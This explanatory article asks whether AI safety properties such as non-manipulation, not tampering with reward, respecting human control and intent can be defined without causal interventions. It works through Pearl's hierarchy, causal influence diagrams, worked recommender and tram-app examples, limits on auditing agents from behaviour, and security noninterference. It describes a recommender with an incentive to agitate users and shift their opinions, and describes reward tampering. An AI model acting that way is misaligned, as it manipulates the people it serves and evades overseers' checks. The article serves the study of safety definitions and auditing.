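# Can AI safety properties be defined without interventional concepts?

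## What is an interventional concept, and which safety properties may need one?

Before a developer can train an AI system not to manipulate its users, or an auditor can check whether it does, someone has to define manipulation precisely enough for a proof or a test. Some researchers hold that properties such as manipulation concern what a system brings about in the world, so any sound definition has to refer to causes. Others have proposed definitions that leave causes out and use only correlations, forecasts of the system's behaviour, or a full list of its outputs for each input.

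The disagreement is sharpest over four properties. One is that a system does not manipulate people. A salesman manipulates a customer when he makes her panic about missing the offer so that she signs the contract before reading it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues mention "intentional and covert influence" as one definition of manipulation in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*. Another is that a system does not tamper with its reward. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a reward, which is a number for how well they did. A system tampers with its reward if it raises the number by altering the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task, as a pupil might change the marks in the teacher's book rather than study.

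Respecting human control means that people can correct or stop the system and that it cooperates, as a learner driver brakes when the instructor tells her to. Another safety property is having, or lacking, a given intent. If a guest opens a window to cool a stuffy room and a wasp comes in, she has caused both effects but intended only the cooling.

All of these seem to depend on what would have happened if something had been different. Would the customer have signed without the panic? Would the guest have opened the window if the air outside had been just as warm? The usual way to make such questions precise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built his theory of causation around interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. An interventional concept is one whose definition refers to what would happen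 under an intervention.

### Seeing green grass and making grass green

A lawn with a sprinkler is a common teaching example. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is always green when the sprinkler is on, and green 30% of the time when it is off. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability, which is how often each sprinkler state and grass color occur together.

| | Grass green | Grass not green |
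|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| Sprinkler off | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the share of B cases in which A also holds. The grass is green in 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51 of all cases, and the sprinkler is on and the grass is green in 0.30 of all cases, so P(sprinkler on | grass green) = 0.30 / 0.51, or about 59%. A neighbour who sees green grass should therefore raise her estimate that the sprinkler is on from 30% to 59%.

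Now suppose she climbs over and paints the lawn green. Pearl writes this intervention as do(grass = green). The probability that the sprinkler is on given this intervention, P(sprinkler on | do(grass = green)), is 30%, the same as before she painted the lawn. The colour now comes from the paint, so it is no longer evidence about the sprinkler. If she had only seen that the grass was green, the probability would have been 59%.

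In the other direction, from sprinkler to grass, observing and intervening give the same result. The grass is certain to be green whether somebody sees that the sprinkler is on or switches it on, because nothing else in this small model affects both the sprinkler and the grass. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* states the general contrast this way: X is associated with Y if observing X is informative about Y, and X causes Y if setting X is informative about Y.

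The 30% cannot be calculated from the table alone. The calculation also assumed that the sprinkler influences the grass and not the reverse, and the four joint probabilities would be the same if the influence ran the other way (the next section proves that such data do not determine the effects of interventions). Pearl (2009) notes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases likewise does not determine whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. He therefore distinguishes associational concepts, which can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, from causal concepts, which cannot. Correlation, regression and dependence are associational, while influence, effect and intervention are causal.

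### Structural causal models

To calculate the result of an intervention one needs a model with the direction of influence built in. A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise, together with probabilities for the noise. Here is a second version of the lawn, with rain as the background factor:

- Rain: yes with probability 0.3, otherwise no.
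- Sprinkler: on if there is no rain, otherwise off.
- Grass: green if there is rain or the sprinkler is on, otherwise not green.

Each equation can be read in only one direction. The grass equation describes how rain and water determine the colour, not how the colour determines the rain. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The probability of an outcome under the intervention is its ordinary probability in the modified model.

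On this lawn, the two kinds of question have different answers even when we reason from cause to effect. If a passer-by sees that the sprinkler is off, it must be raining, so P(grass green | sprinkler off) = 1. If she turns the sprinkler off herself, the grass is green only when it rains, so P(grass green | do(sprinkler = off)) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the records could wrongly conclude that the grass would stay green without a sprinkler. Rain affects both the sprinkler and the grass, and statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

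The edit assumes that one can change a single mechanism without disturbing the others. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) calls this modularity and gives the example of a garden hose. Turning on the hose wets the ground but doesn't change how rain wets the ground. The assumption is easy to accept for a hose, but it is less obvious what it would mean to set a variable like "the user's preferences" without disturbing anything else. Every interventional definition of a safety property has this difficulty.

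Evaluating a counterfactual means first inferring the background conditions from what happened in a particular case, then intervening while holding those conditions fixed. If the sprinkler is on and the grass is green on a given day, there can be no rain that day. The probability that the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off is therefore 0, whereas the plain intervention gave 0.3.

### Diagrams with a decision in them

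The equations above contain no agent. To add one, researchers use a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. Arrows run from causes to effects. DeepMind (2022) draws utilities as diamonds and uses dashed arrows into a decision to show what the agent knows when it decides. If Mr Jones operates the sprinkler by hand, rain is an ordinary chance node, the sprinkler is his decision, the greenness of the grass is his utility, and a dashed arrow from rain to sprinkler shows that he sees whether it is raining before he decides. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) applies the same scheme to a coding agent that receives a script and either runs it or refuses. This choice affects both how helpful and how safe the agent is.

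A decision node has no equation until the agent picks a policy, the rule for choosing its action given what it observes. The policy then supplies the node's equation, so the diagram and its equations form an ordinary structural causal model, and the do-operator works on it as before.

In earlier uses of influence diagrams, the arrows did not always stand for causes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) assume in *Agent Incentives* that they do, and note where this assumption is unnecessary. Their results on which observations are worth having before a decision also hold for non-causal diagrams, but most of their other concepts need the causal reading. So even within this framework, some facts about an agent's incentives are not interventional.

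### When an agent has reason to control a variable

The concept from this framework that safety researchers use most is the instrumental control incentive, which is an agent's incentive to influence a variable as a means to higher utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduces an earlier version of the concept with a lecturer who cares about students' test results and has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Going online changes attendance, which changes the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control both. Illness among the students also changes attendance, and the lecturer would abolish it if that were possible, but there is no incentive to control it here because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. There is also no incentive to control the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, because they neither depend on the decision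 nor affect the test results.

The formal definition asks for a slightly odd thought experiment. Imagine that the agent's decision comes in two copies. One copy affects utility only by way of the variable X, and the other affects it by every remaining route. Leave the second copy as the agent chose it, switch the first to some alternative decision d, and see whether expected utility changes. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes (pa), if for every optimal policy π* some alternative d gives

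$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid pa\,]$$

where U is utility as it comes out under the policy and U with the subscript X_d is utility when X takes the value it would have had under d while everything else stays as it was.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender system that chooses which posts a user sees and whose utility is the number of clicks. With invented numbers, suppose a polarising post leaves the user agitated and a mild post leaves her calm, and that she clicks five times when agitated and three times when calm, whichever post she sees. The best policy is to show polarising posts, which get five clicks. If she saw a polarising post but had the mood that a mild post would have left her in, she would click three times. Because changing only her mood changes the number of clicks, the recommender has an instrumental control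 incentive on her mood.

Suppose instead that mood doesn't affect clicks, and people click five times on polarising posts and three times on others. Swapping the mood then doesn't change the number of clicks, so the incentive is gone. But the recommender still shows the same posts, and the user ends up just as agitated and clicks just as often. Her agitation is now a side effect, and the definition deliberately excludes side effects, even those that every optimal policy produces.

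Working through such numbers is often impossible because nobody knows the equations, so Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one choice of equations for the diagram produces the incentive, though the system at hand may not have it. Without such a path, no choice of equations can produce the incentive. A diagram with arrows from post to mood and from mood to clicks meets this criterion in both versions of the recommender, since an arrow stands only for a possible influence.

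The test also suggests repairs. A designer can reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the user's changed opinions. Carey and colleagues warn that this works only if the prediction does not contain the effect of changed opinions. Otherwise another variable serves as a proxy, and the recommender learns the same behaviour even though it has no incentive to influence the variable the designer was watching.

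Researchers still use the path test. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method in which an agent optimises only for the present step and relies on an overseer's approval to account for long-term effects. By this test, an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and its rewards.

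The single-agent definition of an incentive has some serious limits. It shows whether an incentive exists but not how strong it is, and drawing the graph requires knowing the causal relations first. The definition can also fail when there are several agents. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a training set-up in which one component picks actions and another scores them. The first component behaves as if it were trying to control its surroundings, although it has no such incentive under the single-agent definition.

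### Three vocabularies without interventions

The alternatives to all this are of different kinds, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

A correlational definition uses only the joint probability distribution of what is observed. For example, one might define manipulation by the recommender as statistical dependence between the posts it shows and the moods users report. Anyone with enough records could check for this dependence. But the definition is associational under Pearl's distinction, so it must miss something if manipulation includes causal influence.

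A predictive definition depends only on how well a description predicts a system's behaviour. Under such a definition, a chess program intends to win if assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves better than rival descriptions do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, applies this approach to groups of agents, counting a group as a single agent when viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The paper then formalises the idea with causal games, which are causal models of several agents. In 2022, DeepMind published a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, which is interventional as worded. One research programme can evidently use both kinds of definition, but whether predictive definitions would be enough on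 their own is a further question.

An input-output definition uses the system's input-output map, which is the function from every possible input to the system's output, including inputs that never occur. The observed record covers only the inputs, outputs and outcomes that did occur. If a driving instructor never says "stop", the record doesn't show how the learner responds to the word, but her input-output map still includes that response. (A later section discusses whether referring to inputs that never occur already means referring to interventions.) The map doesn't include the effects of the outputs. For example, the recommender's map gives the post for each user profile, but not what the post then does to the user.

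### The claim that such properties need a causal model

The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers use causal models to study agents and their incentives, has made the strongest statement on the causal side. In the 2023 essay series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, its members wrote that many concepts relevant to safe AI, including influence, response, intent and manipulation, "cannot be grasped without a causal model of the world".

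Everitt, Hammond and colleagues give the reasons in the opening essay of the series. Influence and response are themselves causal concepts. Intention concerns the reasons for an action, which they treat as its causes, and the use of means to reach ends. Manipulation concerns how someone influenced your beliefs or actions, usually on purpose. Reward tampering and human control are not named in the quoted list, but the group has published causal analyses of both. Human control would involve response, since a system under control has to respond to instructions.

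"Grasped" could mean either defined or measured. On the first reading, any definition of these properties that doesn't refer to interventions will get some cases wrong. On the second, nobody can find out whether a given system has the properties without causal knowledge or experiments. Neither reading implies the other, though people easily confuse them.

An interventional concept can be measured without intervening, as Pearl's example of a disease and its symptom shows. Let the severity of the symptom be y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The effect of the disease, β, is defined interventionally, as how much the symptom would change if somebody raised x by one unit. If the background factors behind the disease and the symptom are unrelated, the covariance of x and y equals β (with both variables on a standard scale),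 and a statistician can estimate β from hospital records without treating any patients. If the background factors are related, the covariance of x and y equals β plus the covariance of those factors, so it gives the wrong value for the effect. Pearl stresses that such correlations can interfere with estimating β but do not change what β is. Estimating β from the records in this way therefore requires assuming that the background factors are unrelated, which is a causal assumption.

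A property can also be defined without interventional concepts but require an intervention to measure in practice. For example, the rate at which a system refuses a certain request is a frequency, and its definition doesn't mention causes. But if only one user in ten million makes that request, a tester who wants an answer within the year will have to submit it herself.

The working group's evidence does not support the two readings equally. The reasons in the opening essay are about what the concepts mean, whereas the essay on incentives argues that one cannot infer most types of incentive without a causal model. That argument relies on a result by Miller and co-authors, which the essay proposes extending in future work to establish which incentives strictly require a causal model. Even the claim about measurement was therefore only partly proved in 2023.

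Pearl's line counts against defining safety properties by correlations, but it concerns the joint distribution of observed variables and does not by itself rule out a predictive or an input-output definition. A defender of correlational definitions can also accept everything Pearl says about influence and reply that manipulation, for the purposes of safety, need not involve influence in his sense. That reply fails if there are two systems that match in every correlation and only one of them manipulates anybody.

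## Can two systems leave the same record and differ in safety?

In a hypothetical town debating a new tram line, a news app shows each user one post, either for the tram (D = 1) or against it (D = 0), and later asks whether she is for the tram (O = 1) or against it (O = 0). Half of the users have a reading history that leans towards the tram (H = 1), and half have one that leans against it (H = 0). The app shows each user the post that matches her history (D = H).

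In world A, the post shifts opinion. Users start out undecided, their reading history has no bearing on what they will decide, and 80% of them end up agreeing with whichever post they saw. In world B, users already hold an opinion, which the app only predicts, and the post changes nobody's mind. Reading history matches opinion for 80% of users, so the post does too.

An auditor who has only the posts and the opinions sees the same probabilities in both worlds: P(D=1) = 0.5, P(O=1 | D=1) = 0.8 and P(O=1 | D=0) = 0.2. These determine the joint distribution of D and O.

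| | For the tram (O = 1) | Against it (O = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the post for (D = 1) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Saw the post against (D = 0) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Now suppose the owner of the app shows everyone the post in favour. In world A, 80% of users end up supporting the tram. In world B, opinions don't change, and 50% support it. So P(O=1 | do(D=1)) is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. If the owner shows everyone the post against, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. The choice of post therefore changes support by 60 percentage points in world A and has no effect in world B.

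Every statistic that the auditor can compute from posts and opinions, including correlation, mutual information, and regression coefficients, is a function of the four numbers in the table. Those numbers are the same in both worlds, so the statistic is too. A larger sample only gives better estimates of them. Influence alone may not amount to manipulation, but if manipulation requires some influence, the app in world B manipulates nobody. A definition that uses only this distribution must classify both apps the same way, so it either classifies the app in world B as manipulative or classifies the app in world A as not manipulative, whatever that app does to its users.

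Asking users for their opinion before they see the post, as well as after, separates A from B, because in B the answers don't change. But another pair of worlds can easily match on all three variables. In one, the post changes minds, while in the other a council leaflet changes the same minds and the app has worked out from postcodes who will get the leaflet. Each extra variable in the record rules out some explanations but not others.

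Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this ambiguity in general terms. A model can predict people well by learning what they are like or by steering them towards its predictions. They split a newly deployed model's error into its error on the data that the old model produced and the change in error that deployment causes. Suppose the old app chose posts by coin toss, and we treat the new app's post as a forecast of the user's opinion. After deployment, the new forecast is wrong 20% of the time in both worlds. On the old app's data, it would have been wrong 50% of the time in world A and 20% in world B, so steering removed 30 percentage points of error in A and none in B. But calculating this split requires data from both apps, and replacing one app with another is an intervention.

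### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The tram example is one case of a general result. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions into three layers. Questions of seeing, such as what a symptom tells us about a disease, can be answered from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Questions of doing, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin, require interventional distributions. Questions of imagining, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache, require counterfactuals. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the facts at one layer almost never determine all the facts at a higher layer.

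"Almost never" has a technical meaning here. If we drew a structural causal model over a fixed list of variables at random, from any smooth probability distribution, the probability that its lower-layer facts settle all its higher-layer facts would be zero. Such models are still possible, just as a dart can land on the exact centre of a board even though the probability of that is zero. Engineers don't draw their systems at random, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that any particular AI system is ambiguous.

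*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states that, without further assumptions, the observed joint distribution never determines every interventional fact. Interventional facts, however, sometimes determine all the counterfactual ones. In a fully deterministic system, for example, experiments also determine what would have happened otherwise.

The gap between interventions and counterfactuals matters for safety too. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half of users support the tram whichever post they see. Perhaps the post affects nobody. Or perhaps half of the users adopt the view in the post and the other half adopt the opposite view, so that every user's opinion depends on the post. Ibeling and Icard give equations with this structure, in which no experiment shows an effect although each outcome depends on the treatment. Defining manipulation by what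 happened to a particular person therefore requires more than average effects. Ibeling and Icard also prove that no amount of experimental data could verify an assumption strong enough to close this gap in general.

### Two lenders that no statistical test can tell apart

Fairness researchers found the same problem with credit scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test for discrimination "oblivious" if it uses only a person's group, her actual outcome (say, whether she repaid the loan) and the score the lender gave her. They propose such a test, then construct two scenarios that no oblivious test can distinguish.

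In one scenario the lender's score combines an applicant's financial activity with a marker of her group, such as the languages she speaks at home. The marker improves the predictions because the groups repay at different rates, but using it looks like profiling. In the other scenario the lender scores people by wealth alone. The chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups. Most people would find this lender easier to defend.

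The algebra behind the match is short. Let group a and outcome y each be −1 or 1, and let the odds of repayment in group a be e^(2a). Financial activity x is the outcome plus standard normal noise, so learning x multiplies the odds by e^(2x). The profiling lender's score is r = a + x. The odds of repayment for someone in group a with score r are then

$$e^{2a}\cdot e^{2(r-a)} = e^{2r}$$

and the group has dropped out. Given the score, repayment no longer depends on the group, just as it doesn't in the scenario with wealth. Hardt, Price and Srebro choose the distribution of wealth within each group to match that of the profiling scores, and the two joint distributions of group, outcome and score become identical.

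Giving the auditor the underlying features does not help, because the wealth column is the sum of the other two and either causal story fits all the numbers. To choose between the stories, she would have to know what the columns stand for or make causal assumptions about them. In the tram example, the missing fact was the size of an effect on users. Here it is how group membership gets into the score, so the problem also arises for properties that concern why a system acts as it does, such as intent.

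### When the observer knows what every decision does

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about an AI agent by watching it. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility in an internal structural causal model of the world. They also assume that the agent is what they call grounded, meaning that for every decision d, its internal model gives the same distribution over all variables after do(D = d) as the real environment does. A grounded agent is therefore right about the effects of each of its decisions in its training environment. The observer doesn't know what else the agent's model contains.

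Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Z is the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if she does well. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Type | Blood pressure Z | Y under treatment 0 | Y under treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1, and needs to know which treatment the system will prefer for them. Types 1 and 4 have Z = 1 anyway, so nothing changes for them, and treatment 1's benefit to type 1 adds 0.2 to its average advantage across all patients. Nobody has seen the other three types, which make up 60% of patients, with Z = 1, so treatment 1 might be better for all of them or worse for all of them. Its average advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6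 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues report these limits as two worst cases, −0.4 for treatment 1 against treatment 0 and −0.8 for treatment 0 against treatment 1. Since both are negative, the observer can't rule out either choice. The paper gives two internal models that fit all the data but predict different outcomes for the new patients. In one, 20% do well under treatment 0 and 80% under treatment 1. In the other, 80% do well under treatment 0 and 40% under treatment 1.

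If the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, but not how, then by Theorem 3 of the paper she can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent has done so far. Knowing more about the new setting may narrow the possibilities. For example, if she knows that 90% of patients at a new hospital have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training, the worst case for treatment 1 is about −0.55. For treatment 0 it is still −1, the lowest value possible.

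Theorem 5 concerns whether the agent considers its own decisions fair. The measure is how much expected utility would change, according to the agent's model, if people in one group had belonged to another. Utility runs from 0 to 1. If the group's average utility is m, the data restrict this change to the interval from −m to 1 − m, or from −0.7 to 0.3 when m = 0.7. The interval always contains 0 and has width 1, so behaviour can never establish that the agent regards its decisions as unfair, or that it regards them as nearly fair.

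Harm is different, because the data do constrain it. In the paper, a decision harms a patient if she does badly under it and would have done well under a default decision. In the table, 40% of patients do well under treatment 0 and 60% under treatment 1. Even if everyone who does well under treatment 0 would also do well under treatment 1, 20% of patients do well only under treatment 1. Treatment 0 therefore harms between 20% and 60% of patients relative to treatment 1. In general, if a share p do well under the decision and a share q under the default, the share harmed lies between max(0, q − p) and min(q, 1 − p).

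According to Theorem 6, such limits exist, but the printed interval, from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q), doesn't match the paper's definition of harm. If everyone does well under both decisions, the interval gives a harm of 1, although neither decision harms anybody. The qualitative conclusion still holds once the interval is corrected.

The observer in these theorems already knows the effect of every decision on every recorded variable. In the tram example, she would know from the outset that the post is worth 60 points in world A and nothing in world B. The paper therefore shows that someone who knows a system's influence on people exactly may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a changed environment or work out its counterfactual beliefs. It does not show that a record of behaviour hides that influence, so the result matters more for intent than for influence. Bellot and colleagues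 also warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback is important, and an app that retrains on opinions it has helped to form has feedback.

### Logging everything the policy sees

Bellot and colleagues explain in a footnote and a lemma how an observer could learn the effect of every decision without running experiments. Their explanation is also a good reply to the tram example. The auditor in that example couldn't tell the worlds apart using posts and opinions, but she didn't have the reading histories. A recommender is software, so its developer can log everything the policy sees.

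Whatever affects both the post and the user's opinion can reach the post only through the policy's inputs. Apart from the inputs, the choice of post depends only on the program and its random numbers. Among users with the same inputs, then, it is unrelated to what they already think. And the inputs exist before the post does, so changing the post would not change them. These two facts give the adjustment formula:

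$$P(O=1 \mid do(D=d)) = \sum_h P(O=1 \mid D=d, H=h)\,P(H=h)$$

The right-hand side contains only ordinary probabilities. For each history, it takes the share of supporters among users with that history who saw post d, then averages these shares, weighting each by how common the history is among all users.

For example, the app could depart from the reading history for a random 10% of users. Here are the expected logs for 1,000 users.

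| History | Post | Users | For the tram, world A | For the tram, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 450 | 360 | 360 |
| For | Against | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Against | For | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Against | Against | 450 | 90 | 90 |

The worlds now differ, but only among the 100 users whose post didn't fit their history. For d = 1 the formula gives 0.5 × 360/450 + 0.5 × 40/50 = 0.8 in world A and 0.5 × 360/450 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.5 in world B. These are the interventional probabilities from the start of the section, and the owner got them without showing everyone the same post.

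Companies use the same idea to judge a new recommender from the logs of an old one, which they call off-policy evaluation. A common method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each logged outcome R in proportion to how much likelier the new policy is to take the logged action:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(D_i \mid H_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(D_i \mid H_i)}\,R_i$$

If the new policy always shows the post in favour and R is 1 for a supporter, world B gives (360/0.9 + 10/0.1)/1,000 = 0.5 again. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, observe that there is no confounding here "by construction", because the designer sets the probabilities. A hospital analyst studying doctors' decisions has no such guarantee, because doctors notice things about patients that they never write down.

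The precision of the estimate depends heavily on how the old policy varies. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new policy that would choose among the ten best. A thousand records from an old policy that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that chose uniformly at random.

The method also assumes that a user's outcome depends only on what the app showed her. Douglas and colleagues find this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation, but warn that it may fail for feeds with several slots and for social platforms. The assumption is more doubtful for political opinions than for playlists, because neighbours talk to each other about issues such as tram lines.

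Using the formula also requires knowing that H is an input, which nobody can tell from the numbers alone. If H instead listed the articles each user read after the post, adjusting for it could remove part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

### Policies that never vary

The original app always showed each user the post that matched their reading history. Nobody with a history against the tram ever saw the post in favour, so P(O=1 | D=1, H=0) is 0/0 and the formula is undefined. In both worlds, the log contains 500 users whose history and post were both in favour, 400 of whom support the tram, and 500 users whose history and post were both against, 100 of whom support it. The two logs are identical even though they include every input.

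Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove this in general for predictions that affect their own outcomes. If the predictor is deterministic, a log of inputs, predictions and outcomes does not determine the effect of the predictions, because the log fits equally well with the hypothesis that outcomes depend only on the inputs. They also show that if the predictor was randomized, the log does determine the effect of any prediction that it gave with positive probability to people with the same inputs.

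They also find ways around the problem for deterministic predictors, but these require further assumptions. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ, where x is the input and ŷ the prediction, and the predictor is quadratic, with ŷ = γx² + ξx. The outcome is then (α + βξ)x + βγx². Any curvature must come from the prediction, and since the developer knows γ, she can work out β. This works only if the input's own effect is linear. If the predictor instead sorts people into classes at a cut-off, she can look for a jump in outcomes there, provided nothing else jumps at the same point.

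*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) reports that large industrial systems often use deterministic policies, because choosing at random from a huge catalogue is inefficient and risky. In its toy example, there are six ways to rank three items. The old policy always shows the same ranking, but the new one would show it only 10% of the time, so the log has no data on what the new policy would do in the other 90% of cases. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) points out the same problem in advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and nobody sees the other advertisements.

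Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem partly by using the randomness in what users click. Their estimate is unbiased if users click only items under the new policy that they also sometimes clicked under the old one, and if an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the other items in the list. A developer could also make the policy vary a little, though whether that would count as intervening is debatable (a later section discusses this).

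### Measuring influence and defining it

Worlds A and B prove that nobody can measure influence from posts and opinions alone. Measuring it doesn't always take an experiment, because a log of the inputs is enough if the policy sometimes varies. But the auditor still needs causal knowledge, in line with an old adage that Bareinboim and colleagues cite, "no causes-in, no causes-out". She has to know that the log contains every input and that the inputs came before the post, and she learns this from how the developer built the app.

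Like Pearl's estimate of a disease's effect on its symptom, the adjusted sum measures influence under certain conditions but doesn't define it. The sum is a function of the joint distribution of H, D and O, but it can't serve as a correlational definition of influence. It has no value for the app that never varies, even though that app still moves its users' opinions in world A. The definition would also have to specify which variables to sum over, and "the inputs that determine the post" is already a causal description.

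This argument applies only to definitions based on the record alone. A definition could also use the system's input-output map, but that map doesn't determine how the system influences its users. The apps in worlds A and B can run the same code and show the same post for every possible history, because the worlds differ only in how people respond. One could use "safe" in a sense that makes the two systems equally safe and locates the difference in their users, but a developer who promised not to shift people's politics would keep that promise in world B and break it in world A. The map does cover properties that concern only the system's own responses, such as whether it would stop if somebody told it to.

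## Is a full input-output description already interventional?

A definition based on a system's input-output map contains no causal graph or do-operator, so it seems that some safety properties, such as whether a chatbot would abandon a task if told to, can be defined without interventions. But most possible inputs never occur, and a claim about what the system would do with them may already be a claim about interventions. Computer security has used an input-output definition since 1982, and researchers have since worked out how it relates to causation.

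### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* to state precisely which users must learn nothing about which other users' actions. It requires that what one group does with certain commands "has no effect on what the second group of users can see". The test compares two runs from the same starting state, one with the full sequence of commands and one with the first group's uses of those commands deleted. For every possible sequence, the second group must see the same output in both runs.

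A common later version divides the inputs and outputs into secret and public channels. If two input sequences differ only in the secret part, the public outputs must be the same. Let q(i) be the output sequence of system q for input sequence i, and let ↓L mean "keep only the public part". Then q has noninterference if, for all i₁ and i₂,

$$i_1{\downarrow}L = i_2{\downarrow}L \;\Rightarrow\; q(i_1){\downarrow}L = q(i_2){\downarrow}L$$

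For a machine that behaves partly at random, the public outputs must have the same probabilities.

For example, a clinic might use a machine to book its only treatment room. A doctor can book the room for a patient on the secret channel, and a receptionist can ask on the public channel whether the room is free.

| Secret input, morning | Public input, afternoon | Public output |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor books the room | Receptionist asks | "Taken" |
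| Doctor does nothing | Receptionist asks | "Free" |

The receptionist does the same thing in both rows but gets different answers, so the machine violates noninterference. She can work out that a patient is coming. A machine that always answered "ask the doctor" would satisfy noninterference.

Now suppose the doctor has booked the room every morning since the clinic opened. The record contains only bookings and the answer "taken", so a machine that always prints "taken" would have left the same record. That machine satisfies noninterference, but the clinic's machine doesn't. Their input-output maps differ only for a morning without a booking, which has never happened. Noninterference therefore can't be defined from the record alone.

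Correlations can also suggest a leak where there is none. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990) describes a system that takes text from public users and copies it to a secret audit file before saving it in the public file, so that nobody can avoid the audit by crashing the system. The secret file at any moment predicts the public file a moment later. Yet no secret gets out, because the text came from the public users. McLean concluded that a breach requires causal dependence as well as statistical dependence.

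He also found a gap in the definition of noninterference. A system that generates cryptographic keys from public seeds has no secret input, so it satisfies the definition even if it displays every key on a public screen. His remedy was to treat the system's programs as inputs too. The properties that an input-output map can express therefore depend on what we count as an input.

### Interference as a causal effect

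In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), Tschantz, Datta and colleagues proved that interference is equivalent to a causal effect. They represent the machine as a structural causal model, with a variable for each input, output and internal state at each time step. The equations for states and outputs come from the machine's rules, and those for inputs come from the users' behaviour, since people may react to what they have already seen.

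According to their Theorem 3, a machine has interference if and only if there are public inputs ℓ and two sequences of secret inputs, h₁ and h₂, such that

$$P(\text{public outputs} \mid do(\text{secret}=h_1), do(\text{public}=\ell)) \neq P(\text{public outputs} \mid do(\text{secret}=h_2), do(\text{public}=\ell))$$

In the clinic, ℓ is the receptionist's question, h₁ is a booking and h₂ is no booking. The probability of "taken" is 1 under h₁ and 0 under h₂.

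In the proof, setting all the inputs deletes the users' equations and keeps the machine's, which leaves the machine running on a fixed input sequence. Its output probabilities under the intervention are therefore the same as those in its input-output map, and substituting them into the definition of noninterference gives the theorem. The theorem is close to a translation, since the model's equations are the machine's own rules. In practice, it lets people study information leaks with the methods scientists use for drug trials, even when they can't read the code.

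### What an outsider can find out

Suppose an analyst has access to one running system and can choose some of its inputs, but can't read its program, look at its internal states or return it to its starting state. Tschantz and colleagues prove that under these conditions, any method that ever reports interference will sometimes raise a false alarm, even if the analyst sees every input and output. Any run that leads to such a report could also have come from a machine that ignores its inputs and replays a fixed list of outputs. That machine has noninterference, but the method would report interference for it too.

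Observing a single run can't establish noninterference either, provided there are at least two possible secret inputs and two possible public outputs. Even if the machine behaves perfectly throughout the run, it may be one that would have printed a different public output if the first secret input had been different.

Both results depend on having only one run. Someone who can reset the clinic's machine can try both rows of the table, and the two answers prove interference. The developer of a chatbot with fixed weights can do something similar by starting a fresh conversation. Resetting helps less with proving noninterference, because without reading the program she would have to try every input.

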